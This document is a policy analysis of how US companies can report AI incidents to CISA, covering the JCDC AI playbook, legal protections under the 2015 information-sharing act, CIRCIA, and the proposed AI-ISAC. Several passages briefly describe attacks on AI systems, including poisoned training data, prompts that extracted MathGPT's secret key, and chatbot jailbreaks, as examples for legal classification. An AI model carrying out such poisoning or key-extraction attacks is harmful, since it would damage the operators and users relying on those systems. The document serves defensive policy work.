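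A warning about this kind of mistake can be useful without naming an attacker or the company. It only needs to tell others to check whether strangers can register on their code servers and to keep storage keys out of source code. A utility's AI vendor could do both in an afternoon. These steps would also prevent some poisoning attacks by keeping attackers away from the training data.

It is hard to get companies to report near misses voluntarily. After a breach, a company may need help and may have to tell its customers anyway, but a company that finds a vulnerability and quietly fixes it gains very little by telling the government. In Clearview's case, an outsider found the problem. The playbook can remind well-meaning companies that near misses are worth reporting, but it offers them no reward beyond the reports they may receive from others.

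### Has anyone used it?

There is little public evidence on how well this process works. As of early December 2026, CISA appears to have published no count of the AI incidents and vulnerabilities companies have reported under the playbook, and no public advisory seems to credit a playbook report. The three examples in the playbook date from 2020 to 2023 and were public well before CISA wrote it, so they can't show that the process works.

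Operators may still have sent reports. CISA removes the names of victims, and a warning marked TLP:AMBER wouldn't appear on a public website. A company might have received timely help that nobody outside JCDC will hear about. But an operator deciding whether to spend a day on the checklist has no record of past results. A yearly count of reports, and of how many led to a warning, would provide one without identifying anybody.

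ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* describes the closest thing to a published result, which is advice that CISA and four allied agencies issued in October 2026. (Tokens are the small pieces of text in which AI providers measure and charge for use.) The guidance covers "denial-of-wallet" attacks, in which someone runs up the victim's AI bill, and attacks that use up the victim's quota so that legitimate users can't get an answer. MathGPT's stolen key made similar harm possible. The agencies advise infrastructure operators to keep manual fallbacks in case their AI becomes unavailable. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published the guidance. The description doesn't connect it with a report to JCDC, so the similarity to the MathGPT case may be a coincidence.

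Government bodies can also learn about AI incidents without the playbook. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a November assessment from the audit office of Congress, highlights two recent cases in which attackers used AI. In one, attackers had several AI agents test malicious code against security products, and in the other, they used commercial AI services to exploit weak passwords on a large scale. Both cases involve misuse of AI rather than attacks on it, so they don't directly test the playbook. But GAO took both from industry reporting, which suggests that security companies' publications remain an important source even for federal auditors.

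CISA seems not to have issued a second edition of the playbook, although it promised periodic updates in the fact sheet and a commentary in CyberScoop predicted regular ones during 2025. A revision could easily fix the gaps in the checklist, such as the missing questions about training data.

### Lessons from an older sharing system

CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) has a much better documented record. The system, which began in 2016, passes internet addresses, hashes and similar data between computers in a standard format. Participation is free and voluntary. The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) reviewed it in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The review shows how a voluntary scheme at the same agency has fared over several years, though it doesn't assess JCDC or AI reports.

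The number of indicators and defensive measures shared through AIS rose from about 1.05 million in 2023 to 10.28 million in 2024. Most of the increase came from a single cybersecurity platform, which joined in March 2024 and added more than 4 million items to each of two collections, one for federal agencies and one open to all participants. It supplied 83 percent of the first and 89 percent of the second. Without its contributions, the 2024 total would have been below 2.3 million. The total had earlier fallen from 9.9 million in 2021 to 0.8 million in 2022, after a federal participant that had shared about 9 million items left.

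The number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 105 in 2024. Most of the loss was outside the federal government, where membership dropped from 252 to 87. DHS OIG found that CISA had not done enough to recruit new members. The participants OIG interviewed called the system useful, but only 10 of the 135 it approached gave any feedback, and those who had lost interest in the system were probably less likely to respond.

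A count of AI reports could mislead in the same way. If one large AI developer sent JCDC a thousand malicious prompts a month, the total would be high even if no water utility had ever sent a report. The number of organizations reporting, and their sectors, would be more informative.

AI reports also take more work than AIS indicators. A company connected to AIS can send an indicator with little human effort. A playbook report may take an engineer, a lawyer and the vendor several days, and someone at CISA then has to understand it. Participation in AIS fell this far even though taking part requires little effort, so small utilities seem unlikely to start submitting playbook reports unprompted.

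### Staff and money

JCDC has had fewer people to do this reading since July 2025, when a contract with the technology firm ICF lapsed after the Department of Homeland Security failed to renew it in time. JCDC went from more than 100 ICF contractors to 10, according to people who spoke anonymously to Cybersecurity Dive. They said JCDC had only a small federal staff and relied on contractors for everyday work such as writing memos, arranging meetings and keeping in touch with other agencies. A CISA spokeswoman said the agency was taking steps to avoid any effect on its operations, but CISA would not say what those steps were.

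The account relies on unnamed sources, though two of them separately confirmed the size of the loss. It describes one moment, and it isn't publicly clear how many of those people CISA has since replaced. Still, the timing was bad because the playbook was six months old, and a new reporting scheme needs staff to answer the first reports promptly if companies are to keep reporting.

CISA as a whole was still rebuilding in June 2026 after losing roughly a third of its workforce, according to *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026). Layoffs also hit the division that manages CISA's relations with outside organizations. A source told Cybersecurity Dive that, before those layoffs, a government shutdown had forced the division to cut off contact with its foreign partners.

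A longer interruption followed in 2026. Gottumukkala (2026), then CISA's acting director, told a House committee on 11 February that a shutdown of the department would strain cyber response, delay work with outside partners, and pause work on a rule under a 2022 law that will require infrastructure operators to report certain cyber incidents. The shutdown began three days later and lasted until 30 April, a record, according to GovCIO Media's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities*.

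Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that the department would rebuild parts of CISA. Yet the administration's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would cut 867 positions and leave the agency with 2,865 employees, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Of those 867 positions, 301 were already vacant. The request would also take about $29 million from JCDC and a related data-sharing program, the Joint Collaborative Environment. CISA said it expected to make up that money through more efficient contracts. Congress may change the request.

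An executive order in June 2026 gave CISA more AI work. It told CISA to issue security directives for federal agencies and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate, according to Federal News Network's *CISA close to issuing new cyber AI directive* (2026). These tools might help a small utility notice an intruder in its records and draft a report about it. They could also bring JCDC more reports, and for each one someone would still need to phone the vendor to ask which version of the model was running.

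## Legal protection for those who share

The electricity company's lawyer will probably want to read its report on the altered demand records before it goes to CISA. The report would disclose that an outsider got into the company's database, describe a vendor's product, and perhaps include customers' meter readings. The 2015 Act reduces the legal risk of sending it by protecting those who share *cyber threat indicators*, such as signs of an attack, and *defensive measures*, such as a way of blocking one. CISA notes in the playbook that information about AI is protected only to the extent that it fits one of these two definitions.

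### What the 2015 Act gives a company

The Act lets companies share indicators and defensive measures with governments and with each other, even where another law might forbid it. A water utility can therefore warn its ISAC or a neighboring utility without involving CISA. Defense Daily reported that the Department of Homeland Security explained how the protections apply to sharing between companies in guidance updated in June 2016.

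All sharing must have a "cybersecurity purpose", which means protecting a system or its data from a cybersecurity threat or a security vulnerability. The sender must always remove any personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat, such as the names attached to household meter readings. Companies that receive the information must protect it and obey lawful restrictions the sender places on it, which gives a Traffic Light Protocol marking some legal weight.

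Immunity from lawsuits is the protection companies mention most. A court must dismiss a suit against a company for sharing or receiving an indicator if the company followed the Act's rules. To be immune when sharing with the federal government, a company generally has to use a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security, though an email or a web form can be enough. If the electricity company wrote only to the FBI, it would keep most of the other protections but probably not immunity. Publicly owned water and power utilities also qualify, because the Act treats them as private entities when they provide utility services.

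The immunity covers only the act of sharing, so if the intruder also copied customers' bank details, those customers could still sue the company for weak security.

Indicators and defensive measures that a company shares under the Act are exempt from the federal Freedom of Information Act and similar state laws. Without the state exemption, protection would depend on where the utility is, because state open-records laws range from no explicit protection for infrastructure information to full protection (CISA, 2024).

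Regulators may not use shared indicators to regulate or punish a company's lawful activities. If the electricity company's report reached its state utility commission, the commission could not fine the company based on that report. The commission could still investigate facts it learned elsewhere, and regulators responsible for cybersecurity may use shared information when they write new security rules. The law firm Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) summarizes the Act as limiting federal agencies' use of shared information to cybersecurity purposes, but agencies may also use it to respond to specific threats of death or serious harm and to investigate certain crimes, including identity theft and espionage.

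A company that shows its lawyer's advice to an outsider normally risks losing attorney-client privilege, the right to keep that advice out of court. Under the Act, giving an indicator to the federal government does not waive this privilege or trade secret protection. The Act has no such rule for sharing between companies, so the electricity company should leave its lawyer's analysis out of a message to its ISAC.

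The last main concern is antitrust law. Companies may exchange indicators and help each other investigate or stop a threat without violating it, but they may not use the exchange to fix prices, divide markets or swap customer lists. Water utilities rarely need this protection, but electricity generators may, because they compete in wholesale markets where a rival's demand forecast could be worth money.

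The most awkward limit for AI is that the Act leaves existing contracts and intellectual property rights in place. If the vendor's license forbids the electricity company to reveal the model's architecture, the company can't safely assume that the Act overrides the license, even when the architecture is needed to explain the attack. It isn't entirely clear how this limit fits with the immunity from lawsuits. A careful lawyer would ask the vendor for permission or, better, negotiate an exception for security reports before the company buys the model.

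### How much difference the protections make

Health-ISAC, the information sharing center for healthcare, says the Act is very effective and that its immunity has encouraged companies to share information for a decade. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Wiley Rein, links the Act to the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into US telecommunications networks. Companies worked with the FBI to contain the intruders, and the information went to 80 other countries.

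This is fairly weak evidence. Telecommunications companies might well have cooperated with the FBI on such a serious case anyway, and both Health-ISAC's members and the law firm's clients benefit from the protections. Legal protection also doesn't seem to be enough by itself, since participation in Automated Indicator Sharing fell sharply while the Act was in force. Still, the Act may help more by making companies less hesitant to share than by blocking lawsuits, because a company's lawyer can stop a report without knowing how often such reports lead to lawsuits.

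### The three definitions

Under the U.S. Code, something done to a computer system, or by means of one, is a *cybersecurity threat* if it may lead to "an unauthorized effort" to harm that system or its information. The word "may" extends the definition to early steps, such as scanning a network for weak points. A heat wave that makes a forecast wrong is not a threat, because it involves no effort to do harm. The definition doesn't require that a person take the action, so an AI agent that logs in to someone else's server without permission could plausibly qualify.

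The definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes speech and other conduct that the First Amendment protects. It also excludes actions that only break a consumer product's terms of service.

A *cyber threat indicator* is information "necessary to describe or identify" any of several things, including malicious reconnaissance, a security vulnerability, a way of defeating a security control, a way of tricking a legitimate user into helping, an attacker's remote control of machines, and "the actual or potential harm caused by an incident". The last of these could cover a description of the harm from an AI malfunction, if "incident" has the broad reading under which an event can be unauthorized even if nobody is behind it. But the sender would still need a cybersecurity purpose, and a warning about a badly trained dosing model has none unless the model's failure weakens security.

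The word "necessary" limits how much a company can send. An internet address easily meets this requirement because it is only one line long. A report on an AI incident might include several gigabytes of training data, and the company would have to justify sending most of it.

A *defensive measure* is something applied to a system that "detects, prevents, or mitigates" a known or suspected cybersecurity threat or security vulnerability. A filter for malicious prompts would qualify, as would a script that compares training records with an old backup to find tampering. The definition excludes measures that destroy or substantially harm other people's systems without their consent. The electricity company could therefore share its script, but not a program that breaks into the intruder's server and deletes the stolen files.

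### An adversarial prompt, a poisoned dataset and a drift log

The prompts that extracted MathGPT's secret key would almost certainly count as indicators, because they describe a method of exploiting a security vulnerability, namely that the application ran whatever code the model wrote. The model's responses would also count where other engineers need them to recognize the attack. The sender would have to check those responses for personal information before sharing them, because a model can repeat a customer's details.

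By contrast, a prompt that gets a utility's public chatbot to insult people may embarrass the utility, but it doesn't steal data, change the system or stop it working. The chatbot's training to be polite is probably not a security control, since it isn't there to keep intruders out. If the user has only broken the chatbot's terms of service, the exclusion for consumer terms may also apply. Security staff often call both kinds of prompt a jailbreak, so a company can't rely on that label to tell whether the Act protects its report.

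The poisoned records from the forecasting case also fit the definition well, because the dates, the altered values and the pattern of the changes help identify the intruder's method. It is less clear that the rest of the dataset fits. If the intruder altered 2,000 rows out of ten million, the company could protect itself by sending those rows, the correct values and enough of the surrounding data to show the difference. The full dataset might be more useful to an analyst, who could look for changes the company had missed, but sending it would be harder to defend as "necessary" and would probably share more personal information.

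Poisoning can also happen without a break-in. Suppose someone publishes false maintenance advice on a website they are allowed to edit, hoping that an AI developer will collect it as training data. The Act might still cover this as an unauthorized effort to harm the developer's model, but the person could argue that publishing a web page is protected speech. The Act's definition doesn't settle the question.

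The log of the drifting model is the easiest to classify once the engineer knows the cause. The model drifted because customers' habits changed, not because anyone made an unauthorized effort, so the log doesn't describe a threat in the Code's sense. It doesn't describe a security vulnerability either, because a load-forecasting model isn't a safeguard that an intruder has to get past. The updated model that fixes the problem isn't a defensive measure, because it mitigates neither a threat nor a vulnerability.

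Drift can count as an indicator when the model itself does security work. A utility might use a model to spot unusual logins, and the model might start missing intruders as staff change their working habits. A log of its declining accuracy would probably be an indicator, because the decline could help someone defeat a security control. The Act would therefore protect that log, but not a similar log from a model that runs a chlorine pump.

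Legal protection also depends on when the company shares. In July, before the engineer has compared the records, the low forecasts might be a sign of tampering. The Code includes "anomalous activity that appears to indicate the existence of a security vulnerability", and a company could reasonably argue that an early report of unexplained errors meets this test. Once the engineer finds that the records match and the cause is drift, that argument is much weaker, so the company has less legal protection even though it now has better information to share with other utilities.

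The Act does not prohibit the company from sharing the drift log, which it can do under ordinary law. CISA could refuse a Freedom of Information Act request for the log if it contained trade secrets or confidential commercial information. But the company would have no special immunity if the vendor sued, and no antitrust exemption for discussing demand forecasts with other generators, so it would probably tell only the vendor.

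### A law that Congress keeps extending

The Act was always due to expire on 30 September 2025. Congress missed that deadline during a government shutdown and has since renewed the Act for months at a time.

| Period | Status of the 2015 Act |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force |
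| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force |

The renewals changed only the expiry date. The February renewal left the definitions and conditions unchanged, according to the law firm Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026). Wiley Rein explained that this renewal was retroactive to the original expiry date, so it closed the earlier gaps in protection. But a company deciding in October 2025 whether to report an intruder could not have known that Congress would close the gap retroactively.

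The latest extension is part of a stopgap spending law. MeriTalk's *Senate Passes Stopgap Funding Bill Extending Key Tech Programs* (2026) reported that the Senate approved it by 90 votes to 6 on 8 August. The House had set an end date of 4 December in its own version but accepted the Senate's bill in September. Government funding and the Act therefore expire on the same day. Congress could renew both in another stopgap, but a shutdown could interrupt them.

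The ten-year renewal is in a different bill, H.R. 8800, the House version of the annual defense bill. The House passed it by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, Riley reported in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*. Section 1706 would keep the Act in force through 2035. It would also define artificial intelligence and critical infrastructure, and require the government to remain able to share indicators in real time, according to MeriTalk. Defining AI wouldn't by itself protect the drift log, because protection depends on what counts as an indicator or a defensive measure.

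In early November, the two chambers still had to agree on a final defense bill. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed on 14 July, 50 to 46. Minority Leader Chuck Schumer cited military action involving Iran and the bill's total cost, neither of which relates to sharing cyber threats. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, opposes the Act itself. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) described him as a roadblock to otherwise bipartisan efforts because he wants the renewal to address free speech.

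If the Act lapses on 11 December, information that companies shared before then will keep its protection, because the expiry clause has an exception for it. New sharing would remain legal in most cases. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014, before the Act existed, that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to violate antitrust law. But companies would lose the automatic dismissal of lawsuits and the broad exemption from public-records requests. A large bank's lawyers could probably work around that for a few weeks, while a small water utility might wait to share anything until the protections are restored.

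### Meetings under CIPAC and ANCHOR-CI

The 2015 Act protects particular pieces of information, but companies and officials also need to talk, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act affects how they can do so. It requires a federal agency that seeks collective advice from a group of outsiders to announce the group's meetings and open them to the public, so few utilities would describe an unrepaired flaw there.

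The Department of Homeland Security set up the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in 2006 to avoid this problem. Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act lets the secretary exempt an advisory committee from the open-meeting rules, and the department used this power for CIPAC. Each sector had a council of companies and a matching council of government bodies. Their joint meetings were normally closed, and a trained federal official attended each one to check that participants followed the rules.

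CIPAC's legal protection was fairly narrow. It did not cover meetings held only to give a briefing, because nobody at them was forming advice. People could still request records of CIPAC meetings under freedom-of-information law, though CISA could withhold trade secrets and certain other material. DHS's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2022) required participants to mark indicators and other protected information themselves and to follow the law that protected each kind. The charter has no clause that shields participants from lawsuits or antitrust claims.

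The department ended CIPAC in March 2025. A note on CISA's *CIPAC Frequently Asked Questions* cites an executive order of 19 February and a Federal Register notice of 12 March. Infrastructure operators felt blindsided, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, and many lost access to threat intelligence and support they relied on. They had no direct replacement until the department announced ANCHOR-CI, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, in a notice scheduled for 1 July 2026.

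That notice also exempts ANCHOR-CI from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, citing "the sensitive nature of the subject matter". CIPAC had the same exemption from the beginning, although CyberScoop presented it as a key difference between the two. On this point, meetings again have the legal protection they had before March 2025.

Sector bodies nevertheless object that ANCHOR-CI lacks liability protections. Jennifer Lyn Walker, who directs infrastructure cyber defense at the water sector's ISAC, hoped the system would restore the old level of collaboration but found it "concerning without the liability protections and the limited terms", according to WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration*. Errol Weiss, chief security officer at Health-ISAC, said industry leaders had counted on CIPAC's protections to discuss vulnerabilities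 candidly, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. CyberScoop reported that Adrienne Lotto of the American Public Power Association had earlier told Congress that CIPAC's liability protections were critical to open discussion.

These statements are hard to reconcile with the 2022 charter. CISA's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2024) announced a later version, but a department normally needs a statute to create immunity from lawsuits, and section 871 deals with the rules for advisory committees. People in industry may be using "liability protections" to describe several features of CIPAC meetings. The meetings were closed, a federal official enforced the rules, and the 2015 Act covered any indicators that participants exchanged. Courts also give competitors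 some protection from antitrust claims when they jointly petition the government. Company lawyers who had approved these meetings for years could also reasonably feel safe approving another.

The complaint still matters, because executives who believe they have less protection will say less, whatever the old charter contained. The department could address part of the problem by publishing clear rules for meetings, but immunity from lawsuits would need an act of Congress. In HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, the former CISA official Kelly Rae Murray notes that the notice omits many of CIPAC's provisions on ethics, records and procedure, which she expects to appear later in bylaws. Murray now runs a nonprofit that hopes to work with the new councils, so she has a stake in how they develop.

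CISA also has more control over membership. Industry used to organize its own sector councils, but under ANCHOR-CI CISA must approve the councils, their leaders and their members, which could make companies more guarded. The new framework could also help with AI, because it includes industry and regional councils alongside the sector and cross-sector ones. According to Murray, businesses such as cloud providers and data center operators never fit neatly into a single sector. AI developers have the same problem, and an industry council could give them a regular place to meet the utilities that use their models.

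Closed meetings have one advantage over the 2015 Act for an AI malfunction, because their exemption from the open-meeting rules depends on the meeting's purpose and not on whether anyone attacked a system. A council preparing advice on AI in water treatment could discuss the dosing model that failed on wildfire ash. However, the records would be less protected than a cyber threat indicator, and the vendor's confidentiality clause would still apply.

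### Protected Critical Infrastructure Information

An older law, the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, might protect a written report on such a failure. It created the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) program, which CISA's *Information Sharing and Awareness* describes as protecting information and supporting voluntary sharing. The law has no expiry date, so it would still apply if the 2015 Act lapsed.

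To use the program, a company submits information to CISA voluntarily, with a written statement that it expects protection under the 2002 law. If CISA accepts the submission, the information is exempt from federal and state public-records laws. If the company submitted it in good faith, government bodies and private parties may not use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. They can still use the same facts if they obtain them independently. The program doesn't give companies immunity for sharing with each other, so it suits a report to CISA better than a warning to an ISAC.

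On the most natural reading, the program under the 2002 law does not cover an operational problem that has no connection with an attack. The law does include "any planned or past operational problem or solution" at critical infrastructure, including repair and recovery, which could describe a dosing model that stopped working properly and the steps staff took to correct it. But the problem qualifies only "to the extent it is related to such interference, compromise, or incapacitation". The word "such" refers to an earlier part of the definition, which concerns harm from a physical attack, a computer-based attack or "other similar conduct". Rain that washes ash into a river is not conduct, so on this reading a malfunction it caused would not qualify.

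A company may be able to come closer to qualifying for protection by writing a different document. The 2002 law also covers assessments of how well infrastructure could resist an attack. Suppose the water utility studies what would happen if an intruder corrupted its dosing model. The study could describe the ash incident as evidence that staff take six hours to notice a wrong dose, since an intruder would benefit from the same delay. CISA might well accept that study. It would be less likely to accept a plain account of the incident, which other utilities would find easier to use.

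### Mandatory reports under CIRCIA

The sharing described so far is voluntary, but the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will make some reports compulsory once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline for the final rule in October 2025. It then set targets of May and September 2026, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026), and missed both. In June, more than 1,200 people took part in four days of meetings about the rule.

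CISA sent the final text of the CIRCIA rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. It was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. The final text could differ from the proposal, partly because many companies had asked for clearer definitions and less paperwork.

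Under the proposed CIRCIA rule, a company would have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA estimated that about 316,000 organizations would have to comply, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). CIRCIA's protections for those who report, including a bar on lawsuits over submitting a required report, don't depend on Congress renewing the 2015 Act.

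The incident definition that National Law Review quotes contains "without lawful authority". It is narrower than the playbook's in one respect, because the event must "actually" jeopardize a system or its information. If an intruder has reached the training records but changed nothing, the intrusion might count as an imminent danger under the playbook but not have to be reported, unless the intruder has read confidential data.

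Under the proposal, a serious effect on the safety and resilience of a company's operations is one way an incident can count as "substantial". But the event must first be a cyber incident, and the same argument about "without lawful authority" applies. If regulators and courts adopt the narrow reading, a company would have to report a poisoned dosing model within 72 hours but not one that failed on ash, even if both put the same number of people in hospital.

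CISA's voluntary reporting form has a similar emphasis. On 9 November, CISA added terms from MITRE's ATT&CK catalog and more detailed questions, including whether an incident involved malware, hacking, deception of staff or an insider. These changes should make it easier to connect attacks on different companies, but an engineer reporting the ash failure would have nothing to enter under any of those headings.

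## The proposed AI-ISAC and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse

After a utility's lawyer clears an incident report, someone still has to pass it to the other operators that run the same model. CISA can do this through JCDC. In 2025 the White House proposed a separate center for the purpose, the AI-ISAC, but nobody appears to have built it yet. In July 2026 the White House opened a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which mostly deals with flaws in ordinary software rather than AI incidents.

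### What the Action Plan proposes

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released on 23 July 2025, has one sentence on the AI-ISAC. According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, the Department of Homeland Security would lead the center. The department would work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests advanced AI models, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The center would promote "the sharing of AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure sectors.

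The sentence contains no deadline, budget or membership criteria. It appears under "Recommended Policy Actions", so no agency has broken a rule by not creating the center.

The White House also made two recommendations about vulnerabilities. The Department of Homeland Security would advise companies on how to respond to weaknesses and threats specific to AI, and federal agencies would tell the private sector about AI vulnerabilities they already know of, "as appropriate". For example, if an agency found a prompt that made a commercial model reveal confidential documents, it could warn the companies that use the model. Agencies would share this information through existing channels for cyber vulnerabilities, whereas the White House recommended a new body for information about threats.

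The plan also covers incident response. NIST and CAISI would work with industry to include AI in response teams' standards and equipment, such as the "fly-away kits" of gear that teams take to a victim's site. CISA would revise its Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks to require a federal agency's head of information security to consult the agency's chief AI officer, its privacy officials and CAISI. These playbooks are separate from the JCDC playbook and apply to federal agencies, so a water utility would have no duty to follow them.

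The White House also called for AI systems in safety-critical uses to be "instrumented to detect performance shifts" and to raise an alert about possible attacks such as data poisoning. The electricity company could monitor its load forecasts with a simple program that compares each evening's forecast with the demand that followed. If the usual error of 2 percent rose to 6 percent on hot evenings, the program would notify an engineer.

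That comparison would detect drift as readily as poisoning, because it measures only the size of the error. But the proposed AI-ISAC would collect information about security threats. Operators that followed both recommendations would get some alarms that no attacker had caused, and the center would have no obvious use for those.

### How existing ISACs work

In a 1998 presidential directive, the federal government encouraged industry to set up ISACs, and companies have mostly organized them since. Most are nonprofits with boards drawn from their members. An ISAC needs no federal license. To join, a company typically shows that it works in the sector, signs an agreement to keep other members' information confidential, and pays annual dues that rise with its size. The dues pay for analysts and a members' website, and some ISACs also take money from sponsors.

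One exception is the electricity sector's ISAC, which belongs to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. The corporation also enforces reliability standards on power companies. It keeps the ISAC separate from its enforcement work because few companies would tell the ISAC about a security lapse if its staff worked closely with the people who might fine them for it.

State and local governments have an ISAC that for years relied heavily on federal money and was free to members. CISA ended that funding on 30 September 2025, and the nonprofit that runs the center began charging for membership. An AI-ISAC that depended on the department's budget could also lose its funding and have to charge members, and the small utilities that most need free help would be the most likely to drop out.

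An ISAC doesn't have to match one of the sixteen official critical infrastructure sectors. Space isn't one of them, but it has an ISAC. Visner (2026) told a House subcommittee in April that the Space ISAC had over 120 members and belonged to the National Council of ISACs, through which the centers work together. It also runs working groups on subjects such as protecting space systems against quantum computers. AI developers could likewise form an ISAC without AI first becoming an official sector.

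### Who would join, and who would be in charge

Cybersecurity Dive reports that the AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology and attributes this to the government's view that AI security affects every sector. Its members might have only a model in common, whereas members of the water sector's ISAC run similar pumps, answer to similar regulators and often know each other. A bank that uses a language model to summarize loan files could still learn from a hospital that runs the same model, but neither would learn much from a water plant's account of its dosing software.

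It isn't clear whether infrastructure operators would belong to the center. The Action Plan describes sharing across critical infrastructure, whereas Cybersecurity Dive calls the AI-ISAC a center for the AI industry. An industry center would probably let AI companies compare threats and brief the government, and federal agencies could then warn operators. A small group of developers could meet often and build trust, and they can see attempts to misuse their models across thousands of customers.

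But such a group would miss a lot of the AI in infrastructure. The electricity company's forecasting model and the water plant's dosing model probably come from specialist vendors, and the large AI developers may never have heard of them. The plant's own staff would be the first to notice a wrong dose. A workable compromise might be to admit developers and specialist vendors directly and let each sector's ISAC represent its operators. The water sector's ISAC could then ask about the dosing model without every small utility having to join another organization and pay more dues.

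The Action Plan puts the Department of Homeland Security in the lead, which would be unusual for an ISAC. Officials can contribute classified intelligence, or at least a version they can release, and public money could cover dues for members that can't afford them. But companies may share less when the government is present, and a department-run center would be exposed to shutdowns like the one that lasted from February to April 2026. CISA's Nick Andersen told reporters that February that he wanted "the right balance in the approach between government and industry leadership", Nextgov reported. That could mean anything from a federal office with an industry board to a private nonprofit with a federal liaison.

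The government also has to decide whether the center would handle attacks on AI, attacks that use AI, or both. Cybersecurity Dive's examples of possible cases include sophisticated phishing, malware that acts autonomously, and vulnerabilities in AI models. Existing ISACs can already handle phishing, whether a person or a model wrote the email, but a report of a poisoned model needs people who can test models. A center that accepted both kinds of report would probably receive far more about phishing, since attackers can send it to anyone, and its few AI specialists could spend their time on those.

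### Does AI need its own center?

IT-ISAC, the ISAC for the information technology sector, sees no need for a separate AI-ISAC. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, it argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has created an ISAC for phishing or custom malware. IT-ISAC already discusses AI threats in its technical committee and special interest groups. Other ISACs also watch for these threats and exchange information through the National Council of ISACs. Each ISAC can also adapt its advice to its own sector, which would be harder for a single center serving every sector.

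IT-ISAC's best point is that government officials with intelligence about AI threats can already give it to the existing ISACs, which have procedures for handling sensitive material. If agencies are slow to release what they know, a new center would face the same delays.

IT-ISAC would compete with a new center for members and for the government's attention, so it isn't neutral. Its comparison with phishing, which is a method of attack, fits attacks that use AI but not attacks on AI systems such as forecasting models. Operators already share information about attacks on industrial controllers with people who understand controllers, and it seems reasonable to want the same for models.

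The case for a dedicated center depends mostly on patterns that no sector could see alone. Suppose a bank, a hospital and a utility each notice one strange answer from the same model in the same week. Each might tell its own ISAC, which might reasonably see no threat in a single report. The National Council can pass on threats that its members have recognized, but in this case nobody would have recognized one yet. An analyst who received all three reports, along with the developer's record of recent updates, would be more likely to recognize a threat.

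The other consideration is specialist staff, because few people can compare two versions of a model and work out whether someone has tampered with the newer one. A small ISAC probably can't hire such a specialist, and a dozen ISACs certainly don't need one each. This supports having a shared team of analysts, which an existing organization could house, but it doesn't show that AI needs a separate membership body with its own board and dues.

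Andersen said officials wanted to bring together the right resources without accidentally duplicating what private groups already do, according to Nextgov. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, had announced in March 2025, before the Action Plan came out, that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Andersen also wanted to get the design right so that the industry wouldn't later feel it had to create "a separate, parallel group", Cybersecurity Dive reported. Companies may well create one anyway if the government takes too long over the design.

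### Making AI a critical infrastructure sector

In August 2026, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation made a more ambitious proposal that the government designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. Its report, by Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, defines the sector as organizations, facilities and technologies whose "primary purpose" is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI systems. The sector would include AI chips, data centers and trained models.

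Kelly and Maksimov argue that many sectors depend on a small number of models, so one attack could spread through several sectors at once. They want CISA to lead the AI sector's cyber defense. Maksimov told Johnson that CISA already manages eight sectors and has experience with problems that cross sectors. Johnson also reported that designation brings help with incidents, cybersecurity software, access to some federal monitoring systems, and sector-specific threat intelligence, often free of charge.

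Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expects the government to treat at least the most advanced models as critical infrastructure one day, perhaps within the existing information technology sector. But he predicts that agencies would fight over control if anyone tried to settle which of them leads on AI security. He also notes that the space and cloud computing industries have asked for their own designation.

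Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would give AI developers a lead agency to call, which they lack now, but it would do less for the people who use their models. A water utility would stay in the water sector because its primary purpose is to supply water, and its staff would still be the first to see a dosing model fail. The model's vendor might move into the AI sector. The utility and its vendor would then deal with different councils and possibly different federal agencies, although a body like an AI-ISAC could connect them.

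### Sixteen months later

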